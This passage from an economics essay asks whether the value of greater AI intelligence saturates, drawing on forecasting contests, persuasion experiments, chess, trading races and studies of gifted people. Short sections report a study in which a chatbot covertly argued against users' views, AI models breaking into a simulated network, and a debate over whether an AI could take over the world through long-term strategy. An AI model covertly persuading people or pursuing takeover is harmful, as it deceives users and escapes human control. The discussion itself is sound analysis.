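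But developers would pay for better software one step at a time, and the value of each step falls quickly. With an elasticity of one half, making software ten times as productive would add about $550 billion a year to US output. The next tenfold improvement would add $56 billion and the one after that $5.6 billion. If each step costs ten times as much as the last, value relative to cost falls a hundredfold every time. Saturation therefore leads to a step that loses money, and much sooner than a constant g of 3 would. Cheaper computing could make that step profitable later, but even if costs fell tenfold every year, developers would have to wait two years between steps.

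This would be a strong argument against building better software for the tasks that software already does, but superintelligence would cover nearly all cognitive work. In the nearest case in Jones and Tonetti's paper, productivity becomes infinite in cognitive work worth a third of GDP, which raises GDP by 19 percent, or about $5.7 trillion a year. At an elasticity of 0.3, over 99 percent of that gain arrives by the time cognitive work is ten times as productive as now. On these assumptions, developers would have an enormous incentive to build AI that can do all cognitive work, but hardly any to improve it after that. This result supports doubts about the value of going far beyond human ability better than the 2 percent figure does.

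However, the formula measures only how much of each task gets done, so it gives ten copies of an adequate system the same value as one system that works ten times as well. It leaves out anything that more copies could not achieve, such as an invention that removes a physical shortage.

Even if AI raises total income, its developers may receive little of the increase. Charles Jones notes that weak links earn high returns because they are scarce. If AI makes cognitive work abundant, much of the extra income may therefore go to electricians, landowners and equipment makers. Computers are a mild precedent. Their share of business income fell from 4.3 percent in 2000 to 3.0 percent today, but US GDP nearly tripled in dollar terms over that period, so the smaller share is about twice as much money.

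### Whether the bottlenecks stay in place

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) responds to an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's work, in which incomes were only 4 percent above trend by 2040. Coey objects that in their model new ideas improve machines at all tasks on a fixed schedule, whereas in practice companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests treating AI systems as digital workers whose numbers can grow much faster than the human workforce. He doubts that parameters estimated from the past 40 years will still hold with AI, because AI may change how easily scientists find and combine earlier results.

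A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor forecasts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The blogger attributes almost all of his disagreement with Charles Jones to one assumption, the date when robots can do general physical work as well as a typical person. He expects this around the end of this decade, and reads Jones's slower simulation as implying the 2040s or later. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks economic growth requires. He argues that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. He adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of general-purpose AI.

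A reader commenting on Kording's post made the related point that if poor software is the main thing holding robots back, better AI would also increase the supply of physical work. In the two-input economy, P would rise along with I. If P rose only as the square root of I, and the elasticity were one half, a hundredfold increase in intelligence would multiply output by 18, and output would have no ceiling. With P fixed, the same increase would barely double output. Whether returns to intelligence saturate therefore depends less on the formula than on whether P stays fixed as I grows.

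The economists can accept much of this without changing their models. Jones and Tonetti already allow AI to take over new tasks, and growth explodes in their simulations if it takes over all of them. The blogger Coey says that putting his assumptions into Jones's model should produce his forecast. The model already includes something like digital workers, since its capital can completely replace people at any task it is good enough to do. Coey's version would differ mainly in how fast the supply of such workers could grow. He concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model" and that he has not built one.

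History also supports their view. Companies have always had reason to tackle their most expensive bottlenecks, and they used electricity, engines and computers to do it, yet average US income has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. General-purpose robots by 2030 would break sharply with past experience. Charles Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading gradually more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for them. This record is weaker evidence about machines that can learn most tasks, because none of the earlier technologies could.

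Removing the human bottlenecks would still leave others. Conversable Economist notes that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to restrain growth after 2030. Energy would then replace P in the formula, and the limit would rise only as fast as people or machines can build power stations.

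## Ceilings and rivalry in prediction, persuasion and conflict

Thinking needs information as well as energy and machines. A forecaster who has already inferred everything she can from the available facts gains nothing by thinking harder. People can build more power stations, but some missing facts can't be obtained however much they spend.

### Irreducible error and chaos

Suppose a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning an election, in the sense that nobody could give a better estimate from the information that exists today. Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

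p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term, 0.21 in this example, is the irreducible error, which remains even when the forecaster uses the available information perfectly. The second term is the forecaster's own mistake. Someone who says 50 percent can expect a score of 0.25, someone who says 60 percent 0.22, and a perfect forecaster 0.21. The first ten points of improvement lower the expected score by 0.03, and the next ten lower it by only 0.01, to its minimum.

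New information can lower the irreducible error. If a fresh poll showed that the candidate's chance was 90 percent, the error would fall to 0.09. Sosin draws the same distinction in the essay that Noahpinion quotes, arguing that a smarter reasoner is better at filling the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new facts.

Chaos limits prediction even where chance plays no part, because small differences in the starting state grow until they make the forecast useless. The essay *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disc. If you measure the position to within a hundredth of a millimetre, the error passes a centimetre by the fifth collision. An instrument a thousand times as precise would let you predict only about four more collisions. The essay puts the limit for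 weather at two weeks.

Beyond that limit, the best forecast is a simple average, which a modest forecaster can produce as well as a brilliant one. For example, any forecaster can predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, but none can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

Skill can also keep a system out of its chaotic states. AI Impacts, a research group, observes that a machine could beat people at pinball by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board. Expert players already avoid those parts by trapping the ball with the flippers and aiming for a ramp that brings it back.

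### How close people are to the limit

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its experience and what it knew at the start. This explains why Chollet called intelligence a "conversion ratio" in his posts of March 2026. Intelligence converts experience into skill, and there is a best possible rate for doing so. For example, anyone who uses 100 tosses to estimate how often a slightly bent coin lands heads will typically be off by about five percentage points. Halving that error takes 400 tosses, however clever the observer is.

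Chollet believes that smart people are already close to that rate, but only evidence can settle whether they are. Alex Towell, a blogger, replied in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* that Chollet was right to reject measuring intelligence on a single scale, like height, but mostly wrong about the rest. Noah Smith had earlier suggested that whether people are near the limit depends on the task. He expected AI to become a better mathematician than Terence Tao, but thought it might never recommend films much better than thoughtful people do, because there may be little room to improve.

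In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would far surpass people, as it has in chess, in relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They thought that in many others, irreducible error is high and people already perform close to that limit. Their two examples were forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either, particularly if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They acknowledged that the prediction needs some allowance for minor human weaknesses, such as impatience or stating probabilities that are too extreme.

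### Forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus has run contests between AI systems and its professional forecasters since 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores of a team of bots in each contest. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
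| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is negligible, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time if the two teams were equally good. The best individuals were still human, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot. But people took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

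ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first AI system to do so. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement because they often concern one-off events. The benchmark's other questions, which draw on data series such as economic statistics, suit machines.

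The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The objection is fair, but it does not apply to Metaculus, whose professionals competed live and at best tied.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) identifies a different problem, which is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. By 11 August it had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten the price. At least 442 did worse, so a program that copied the price would have outscored them. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price. Their similar scores may therefore reflect information already in the market price and reveal little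 about the limits of either.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has held up so far. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts it among the essay's claims that events have falsified or soon will, but the summer results do not show AI meaningfully ahead of people. A year of parity doesn't show a ceiling at the human level either, because AI would have to match people before overtaking them.

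The trend gives some reason to expect bots to overtake the best human forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander wrote that bots were gaining 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale and should be well ahead of the best people within a year. He called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction "a great test case" and said he had found no decisive refutation of it. He thinks they may be right about other skills too if AI forecasting levels off at the top human level.

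In 2025 Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He reversed his view a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 15 percent chance that any bot would win the site's summer Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. On 20 August, a bot was leading it.

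Part of the remaining gain may come from discipline rather than insight. The synthesis *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that capping extreme probabilities was the practice that best distinguished the stronger bots among the winners in late 2025. Overly extreme forecasts are the sort of minor weakness for which Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to allow some slack.

An AI forecaster can be worth paying for even if it only matches human forecasters. Alexander asked FutureSearch's AI forecaster whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It read 212 sources and gave a 7 percent chance, taking five minutes and costing $8. A human team would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. If forecasting has a ceiling near the human level, developers could still earn money by making forecasts cheaper, but they would have no reason to build a more accurate forecaster.

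### Persuasion and diagnosis

Narayanan and Kapoor limited their second prediction to persuasion against self-interest because they thought existing tests were too easy. Some measured only whether a person believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others measured whether people would donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do willingly.

In a harder test, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that an AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is still voluntary, so this finding is consistent with the narrow form of the prediction. But debate champions are about as skilled as human persuaders get, and the result shows that argument can be more persuasive than they had made it.

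Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. This shows that an AI's power to persuade depends heavily on whether it can make its case directly. Because the experiment compared two methods of persuasion, it cannot show whether a more intelligent chatbot would have been more persuasive covertly.

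Medicine gives clearer evidence that people can be far below the ceiling. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, against 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

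On the hard cases, the system was therefore 47 points more accurate than the physicians, and a perfect successor could add at most 17 more. Accuracy is bound to saturate, but well above the level of the doctors in the study. A team of specialists might have narrowed the gap. The simulation also has less irreducible error than real practice, because it can only score cases whose correct diagnosis is known. Some real patients never get a certain diagnosis, and others forget symptoms or cannot wait for a test.

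### Chess, Go and the weather

Chess programs surpassed the best human players long ago and kept improving. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a program could still consistently beat the program alone, as Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman note in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. No major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since DeepMind's AlphaZero raised the standard of play, presumably because the human partner had become superfluous. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

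In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), the economist Neil Thompson, with Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso, measured how much this kind of progress depended on computing power in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement in these fields. In each, steady gains in performance required exponential increases in computing power.

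Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every tenfold increase in compute adds 200 points. Each gain then costs ten times as much as the last, as in Altman's logarithmic rule. Yet a program with ten times its rival's compute can expect to score 76 percent, whether the rival plays like a beginner or a world champion. The value of each improvement therefore depends on whether the buyer wants to play good chess or to win.

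Chess has an absolute ceiling, since a perfect player cannot improve. Weather forecasting has one too, because of chaos. Forecasts for the next few days have become much more accurate over the decades, but their accuracy still falls sharply with each further day. Weather services could afford the computing behind these gains because it was getting exponentially cheaper. Thompson and his colleagues warned that progress in such fields would become hard to pay for as computing costs fell more slowly.

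### What a small edge is worth

Relative advantage is the value of outperforming a rival, as opposed to the value of an absolute level of performance. In the election example, improving a forecast from 60 percent to the correct 70 percent lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.01. But if a market sells a contract for 60 cents that pays a dollar if the candidate wins, a trader who knows the true chance can expect to make 10 cents on each contract, a return of 17 percent. If everyone knew the true chance, the contract would cost 70 cents and the trader could expect no profit.

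One founder told Alexander that his company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The advantage behind this gain would barely have shown up on a prediction test. The founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems were after the rest.

Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied the extreme case in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). A futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of US shares, so their prices should move together. When one moves first, the fastest trader can buy whichever is underpriced and sell the other. Between 2005 and 2011, competition raised the speed a trader needed to profit from these opportunities, as their median duration fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median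 profit from each one hardly changed.

Spread Networks laid a straighter cable between the two cities at an estimated cost of $300 million, cutting a signal's round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Budish and his colleagues estimated the total profit available from this one pair of securities at about $75 million a year. Investors at large gain almost nothing when two prices agree three milliseconds sooner. They may even lose, because dealers charge everyone more when they fear that a faster trader will exploit an out-of-date quote.

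The speed of light puts an absolute limit on this race, but traders close to that limit will still pay for a tiny lead, because whoever arrives first takes the whole profit. Changing the rules would do more to end the race. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges hold an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so that a lead of a few milliseconds would rarely matter. In a contest like this, the private return to being better depends on the rules for picking a winner.

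Litigation is a less extreme example of rivalry. If two companies are in a dispute over $100 million and each has an even chance of winning, an AI that raises one side's chance to 55 percent is worth $5 million to that side and costs the other side the same amount. If the AI costs $3 million, both will buy it. Their odds are then even again and each is $3 million poorer, while the developer has earned $6 million. Society may gain if courts reach better decisions, but neither company bought the AI for that purpose.

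In war, a modest edge can decide the outcome. The engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled combat in 1916 by assuming that each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the other's size and effectiveness. If two equal armies fight to the finish and one is 10 percent more effective, it destroys the other and keeps 30 percent of its own soldiers. Real armies retreat, hide and run out of supplies, so the model exaggerates the effect of a small edge, but it still helps explain why states value a small military lead so highly and race for it.

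Attackers and defenders of computer networks are in a similar position, and one side can suddenly gain an advantage. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders, in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. A company protected only against the older model would have good reason to pay for better defences, even if its existing ones had always worked before.

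Rivalry can therefore keep demand for intelligence high after its benefit to society has levelled off, but in the long run, rivals won't spend more on a contest than they stand to win or lose. If a dispute is over $100 million, that amount limits what any AI can earn from it, however capable the AI is. A ceiling on skill also limits demand. If both sides already argue a case almost perfectly, a better lawyer can add little to either side's chances and is worth little. Demand lasts longest in contests where there is still room to improve, or where the side with even the smallest lead wins everything.

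### Whether long-term strategy rewards intelligence

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that intelligence helps less the further ahead one has to plan. They distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where people can judge the result on delivery, from long-term goals, such as running a company or a country, where nobody can assess a strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. They argue that over years, as many people react to one another, events become chaotic and an elaborate plan does no better than a simple rule. They expect an AI engineer to dominate human engineers who lack AI tools, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

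Their question is whether AI could take over the world, so they compare an AI that makes long-term plans with people who use short-term AI tools. They think most of AI's power will come from the short-term tools, which people will also have.

Part of their evidence comes from tests Swedish men took when they entered the army. The table shows average cognitive scores, in standard deviations above the mean, and annual earnings in thousands of kronor.

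| Occupation | Score | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executive, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executive, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctor | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economist | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyer or judge | 0.9 | 568 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive tests. Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean.

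That does not follow if leadership also takes other qualities. Suppose companies choose the one man in a thousand best suited to the job. If suitability is normally distributed, these men would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in suitability. If suitability had a correlation of 0.25 with test scores, they would average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on the test, which is what the heads of large companies scored. Intelligence could therefore help at every level and still leave the average executive only moderately above the mean. Scores in the table also rise with company size, which suggests that intelligence does help. In any case, differences among Swedish men are a weak guide to a system far outside the human range.

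Barak and Edelman also argue that long-term strategy is hard to teach to an AI. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error, and it may receive its reward only at the end of a long series of actions. If each action carries a 1 percent risk of a dead end, 37 percent of attempts at a task of 100 actions reach the end, but only about 1 in 23,000 attempts at a task of 1,000 actions do. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had seen little success outside games. Its later successes in programming and science don't show whether it can teach long-term strategy, because people can check programs and proofs quickly, which makes these short-term tasks under Barak and Edelman's distinction.

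Critics object that the argument treats the world as if it always returned to an average, like the weather. Wealth and technology have instead kept growing for centuries, which leaves room for plans that build on earlier gains. Barak answered that simple rules capture most of the predictable trend and the rest is noise. That may be true of forecasting economic growth, but it is less convincing for a company choosing which technology to develop, because the choice itself changes what happens next. As an example from mathematics, a reader of the essay cited Richard Hamilton's long-term programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, whose value became clear only when Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

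*Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos would limit a superintelligence but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. Like the pinball player, an able strategist can choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events. It can also do without long plans. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking and engineering, and a series of short projects in which AI is far ahead might achieve more than a single brilliant ten-year plan would.

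Much of this dispute depends on whether AI can predict the effects of a choice. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. An ordinary forecast gives the chance that a party will win an election, while a conditional forecast estimates how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Strategists need conditional forecasts, but the contests that show parity mostly tested ordinary ones.

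Whether Barak and Edelman are right may matter less to developers than whether a customer could tell. For a company with $10 billion at stake, making decisions 1 percent better is worth $100 million, so even a slight edge in strategy would justify a high price. But a slight edge is hard to distinguish from luck. A customer would need to see about 400 decisions to tell an adviser who is right 55 percent of the time from one who guesses at even odds. A trading firm may make that many in an afternoon, but a board of directors may not face that many strategic decisions in a century.

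## Exceptional ability versus many ordinary minds

Barak and Edelman used the test scores of Swedish conscripts to compare occupations. Sociologists have used similar data to ask whether the highest earners are cleverer than the people just below them. If extra ability stopped mattering among people, that would lend some support to the argument's first premise, that added intelligence is worth less and less beyond some level.

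### Test scores and later success

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores in a compulsory military test. Average scores rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that they levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which about one man in six exceeds. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, even though, according to Linköping University (2023), they earned twice the average wage of the top 2 to 3 percent.

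As with Barak and Edelman's chief executives, a modest average score doesn't rule out a large advantage for the most able. Suppose 100 men in 10,000 are exceptionally able, and 2 percent of them reach the top pay bracket, compared with 0.1 percent of the other men. The bracket then holds two exceptionally able men and about ten others, even though exceptional ability makes a man twenty times as likely to reach it.

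Luck can make the most successful people less able, on average, than the moderately successful. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a simulation by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which each success makes the next one more likely. Moderately skilled agents far outnumber exceptional ones, so most of the longest runs of success go to moderate agents who were lucky early on. Keuschnigg and his colleagues expected lucky breaks and family advantages to have this effect on pay.

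The plateau may also be peculiar to the Swedish data, which, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) points out, cover only men and only cognitive skills. The economist Marko Terviö did not find it among about 347,000 Finnish conscripts. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a preliminary draft, reports that the two countries look remarkably similar below the top tenth of earners. Above that point, Finnish scores rise increasingly steeply with earnings. Among the top 1 percent of earners, 29 percent had the highest of the test's nine grades. Terviö also found that average earnings rose with ability at every level. He could not explain why Sweden was different, though he suggested that the two countries might separate wages from capital income differently, or that future top earners in Sweden might have taken the test less seriously.

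Older doubts about high ability come from a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921. Its subjects had IQs of at least 135, according to *Earnings effects of personality, education and IQ for the gifted* (2011). *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise* notes that some researchers have taken Terman's results as a sign that high aptitude does not guarantee eminence. Within the group, subjects with an IQ one standard deviation higher earned only about 5 percent more, or $184,100, according to the Daily Herald's *How your personality traits affect your paycheck*. The most conscientious subjects earned about 50 percent more than the least conscientious. Gensowski (2018), in *Personality, IQ, and lifetime earnings*, found that personality mattered most for highly educated men.

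Terman's data have serious flaws. He included few poor children, and the Templeton Foundation's *Gifts that keep on giving* says he wrote letters of recommendation for many of his subjects, which may have blurred the differences between them. But even at face value, the 5 percent is a small positive return and doesn't show that more intelligence eventually stops helping.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gives better evidence on differences at the top, because its researchers tested children at about 13 with the SAT, an exam for university applicants. If the children had taken it at 17 or 18, nearly all would have reached the top marks, so their scores would have bunched together and extra ability would have seemed to make no difference. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) reports on more than 2,300 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability. More than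 25 years later, those in the top quarter of the group were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a scientific or literary publication, or an income in the top 5 percent.

Lubinski and Benbow also describe 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for their age in mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 percent earned doctorates, compared with under 2 percent of the population, and 15 percent held patents, compared with 1 percent. In a second group of 259, 37 percent earned doctorates and 9 percent held patents. Part of the gap presumably comes from better schools and encouragement, since adults knew these children were gifted. But differences within the top 1 percent remained when researchers controlled for level of education and quality of university.

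Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, looked for a threshold above which ability stops mattering and found none in four representative samples from the United States and Britain, totaling 48,558 people. For most outcomes, a straight line described the effect of ability about as well as a curve, and allowing for a curve explained on average only another 0.1 percent of the variation. The result rules out the popular idea of such a threshold at an IQ of 120, but it reveals little about the extremes, because a sample of that size would include only about five people at the 1-in-10,000 level.

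### Mathematics Olympiads

Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who last competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, between 1981 and 2000. Contestants can score up to 42 points, and the standard deviation was 11. The table shows their estimates of how the share of contestants with each later achievement changes with ten extra points.

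| Later achievement | All contestants | Change with ten extra points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | +10 percentage points |
| Speaker at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | +1 percentage point |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | +0.3 percentage points |

People who score ten points higher at the Olympiad are nearly 50 percent more likely to earn a doctorate and more than twice as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They also have about 30 percent more publications and 50 percent more citations. Gold medallists are fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with a doctorate from one of the ten leading mathematics departments.

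*Finding Young Einsteins*, a later study by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), covered Olympiads in five subjects and 126 scientific prizes. The researchers found that one in 56 mathematics gold medallists went on to win a major prize, compared with one in 862 former Caltech undergraduates. They found no prizes won by former biology Olympiad contestants. One possible reason is that research in mathematics resembles its contest more closely than research in biology does.

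Prizes exaggerate differences in what people contribute. Only a few mathematicians can win a Fields Medal every four years, so a slightly better body of work can decide who wins. The medal also favours those who bloomed early, because it is only for people up to the age of 40. The ratio of fifty is therefore best read as evidence about who reaches the very top. Citations, a less extreme measure, also rise steadily with the score.

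How much talented people produce also depends on their circumstances. Contestants from low-income countries later published 34 percent less than equally high scorers from rich countries and received 56 percent fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule could not identify the cause, but weaker universities and better-paid careers outside mathematics are plausible explanations.

### What pay leaves out

Terviö notes that in Finland, about 7 percent of the men with the highest score in visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 percent of those below the median. An inventor's salary may reflect little of an invention's value to everyone else. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* repeats an estimate that about 100 scientists saved more than 5.5 billion lives through discoveries such as the measles vaccine and the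 chlorination of water. The estimate is generous because it gives discoverers full credit for advances that others might have made a few years later. But saving even a small fraction of that number would be worth far more than those scientists earned.

Pay can also overstate what someone contributes. The traders who paid for a faster cable between Chicago and New York profited largely at other traders' expense. Able people also choose their work for reasons other than money, and when a mathematician turns down a hedge fund job, ability looks less valuable in the earnings data. So even if the Swedish plateau appeared in every country, it would be poor evidence that ability stops contributing.

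Developers, like salaried workers, collect only part of the value they create, so evidence about pay is closer than evidence about discoveries to the private return in the break-even condition. But unlike a worker, who can do only one job at a time, a developer can sell the same model to millions of customers at once.

### Rosen's superstars

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce very large differences in income. This happens when customers see a lesser talent as a poor substitute for a greater one and when one person can serve a large market at little extra cost.

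Suppose a concert hall holds 1,000 people, who will pay $20 each to hear a good singer and $22 to hear the best one. The best singer brings in $22,000 a night and the good one $20,000. Now suppose both make recordings, which cost nothing to copy, and a million listeners want one recording each. The good singer would cut her price almost to zero rather than sell nothing. The best singer can still charge nearly $2 more and sell to everyone, so the same 10 percent difference in quality now earns her close to $2 million while her rival earns almost nothing.

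A developer trains an AI model once and sells it to everyone, much as a musician sells a recording, although each use of the model also takes some compute. If ten million customers would each gain $30 a year more from the best model than from its nearest rival, its developer could charge them up to $300 million a year more in total, even if the two models' benchmark scores differ only slightly.

The premium depends on Rosen's first condition, which holds for only some uses of AI. A company defending its network may insist on the best model, but someone who wants an email summarized can use a cheap one. The premium also depends on how long the lead lasts. If a rival catches up after four months, the developer collects $100 million instead of $300 million. Because the premium comes from the gap between the best product and the next best, it doesn't measure how much value the technology creates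 or how close the technology is to a ceiling. In the recording example, listeners pay about $2 for something worth $22.

### Beyond the human range

IQ scores rank people against one another. By convention the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so the highest scorer among eight billion people would get about 195 if scores followed a normal curve exactly. A higher score would correspond to a rarity of less than one in eight billion. The "10,000 IQ" that Chollet mocks therefore has no meaning on this scale, and neither does asking what each extra point would be worth at that level.

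The human evidence also does not show whether returns to ability continue far above the best people or stop slightly above them, because studies of people would find the same steady gains in either case. Even the top 1 in 10,000 have brains of roughly ordinary size and a working memory that holds only a handful of items, and none of them can read a million pages in a day or work without sleep. Studies of people who differ slightly in ability therefore cannot measure what a system without those limits could do.

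The absence of a threshold among people weakens the version of the first premise in which returns to intelligence have already run out at the level of a clever professional. Data on people can't show whether returns run out above the level of a Fields medallist.

### More copies instead of a better model

Fifty mathematicians from the leading departments can together expect to win as many Fields Medals as one Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but that doesn't mean the fifty could prove a theorem that the medallist could. AI developers face a similar trade-off between ability and numbers, since a company that doubts the value of a more intelligent model can instead spend its money on running more copies of the one it has.

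Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and someone can check each answer, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

With 300 attempts the chance is 95 percent. If the model has no chance of solving the problem, any number of attempts will fail.

A low average score on a benchmark is consistent with either case. A model could score 1 percent because it has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem, or because it has a 2 percent chance on half of them and no chance on the rest. With 100 attempts at each problem, it would solve about 63 percent of the problems in the first case and 43 percent in the second. More attempts could never raise the second figure above 50 percent.

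Copies of an AI are most useful when their answers are easy to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, so a mathematician can set a hundred copies to work and keep whichever proof is correct. But a company cannot try a hundred long-term strategies and keep the best, so having a good one among a hundred proposals is of little use if nobody can tell which it is.

A better model gains an extra advantage on problems with several steps. Suppose a problem has three steps. A model with a 10 percent chance of getting each step right solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, while a model with a 50 percent chance solves it about once in 8. If someone can check each step separately, most of this advantage disappears, because the weaker model needs only about 30 attempts at single steps and the stronger one about 6.

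Training a better model is cheaper than making more attempts with the old one only if customers use it often enough. If each attempt costs $1 on the earlier problem, which the old model solves 1 percent of the time, a hundred attempts cost $100. For a billion dollars, the developer could train a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time at $2 an attempt. Ten attempts with this model give a 65 percent chance of success for $20, which saves $80 per problem, so the training pays for itself after 12.5 million such problems. Customers won't pay much more than $100 per problem for the better model, because they can get the same result from copies of the old one. That limit doesn't apply to problems that the old model cannot solve at all.

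Greater speed can shorten work in which each step depends on the one before, while adding copies cannot, because copies work side by side. A system that runs ten times as fast finishes a year of such work in about five weeks, and it can learn from one failure before making the next attempt. More memory helps when a problem involves more facts than the system could otherwise consider together. A system that misunderstands the problem will still reach the wrong answer with more speed or memory.

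### Tadepalli's two conditions

Economic models of research often count researchers as if they were interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He considers this implausible. His own model separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of compute produces on those tasks.

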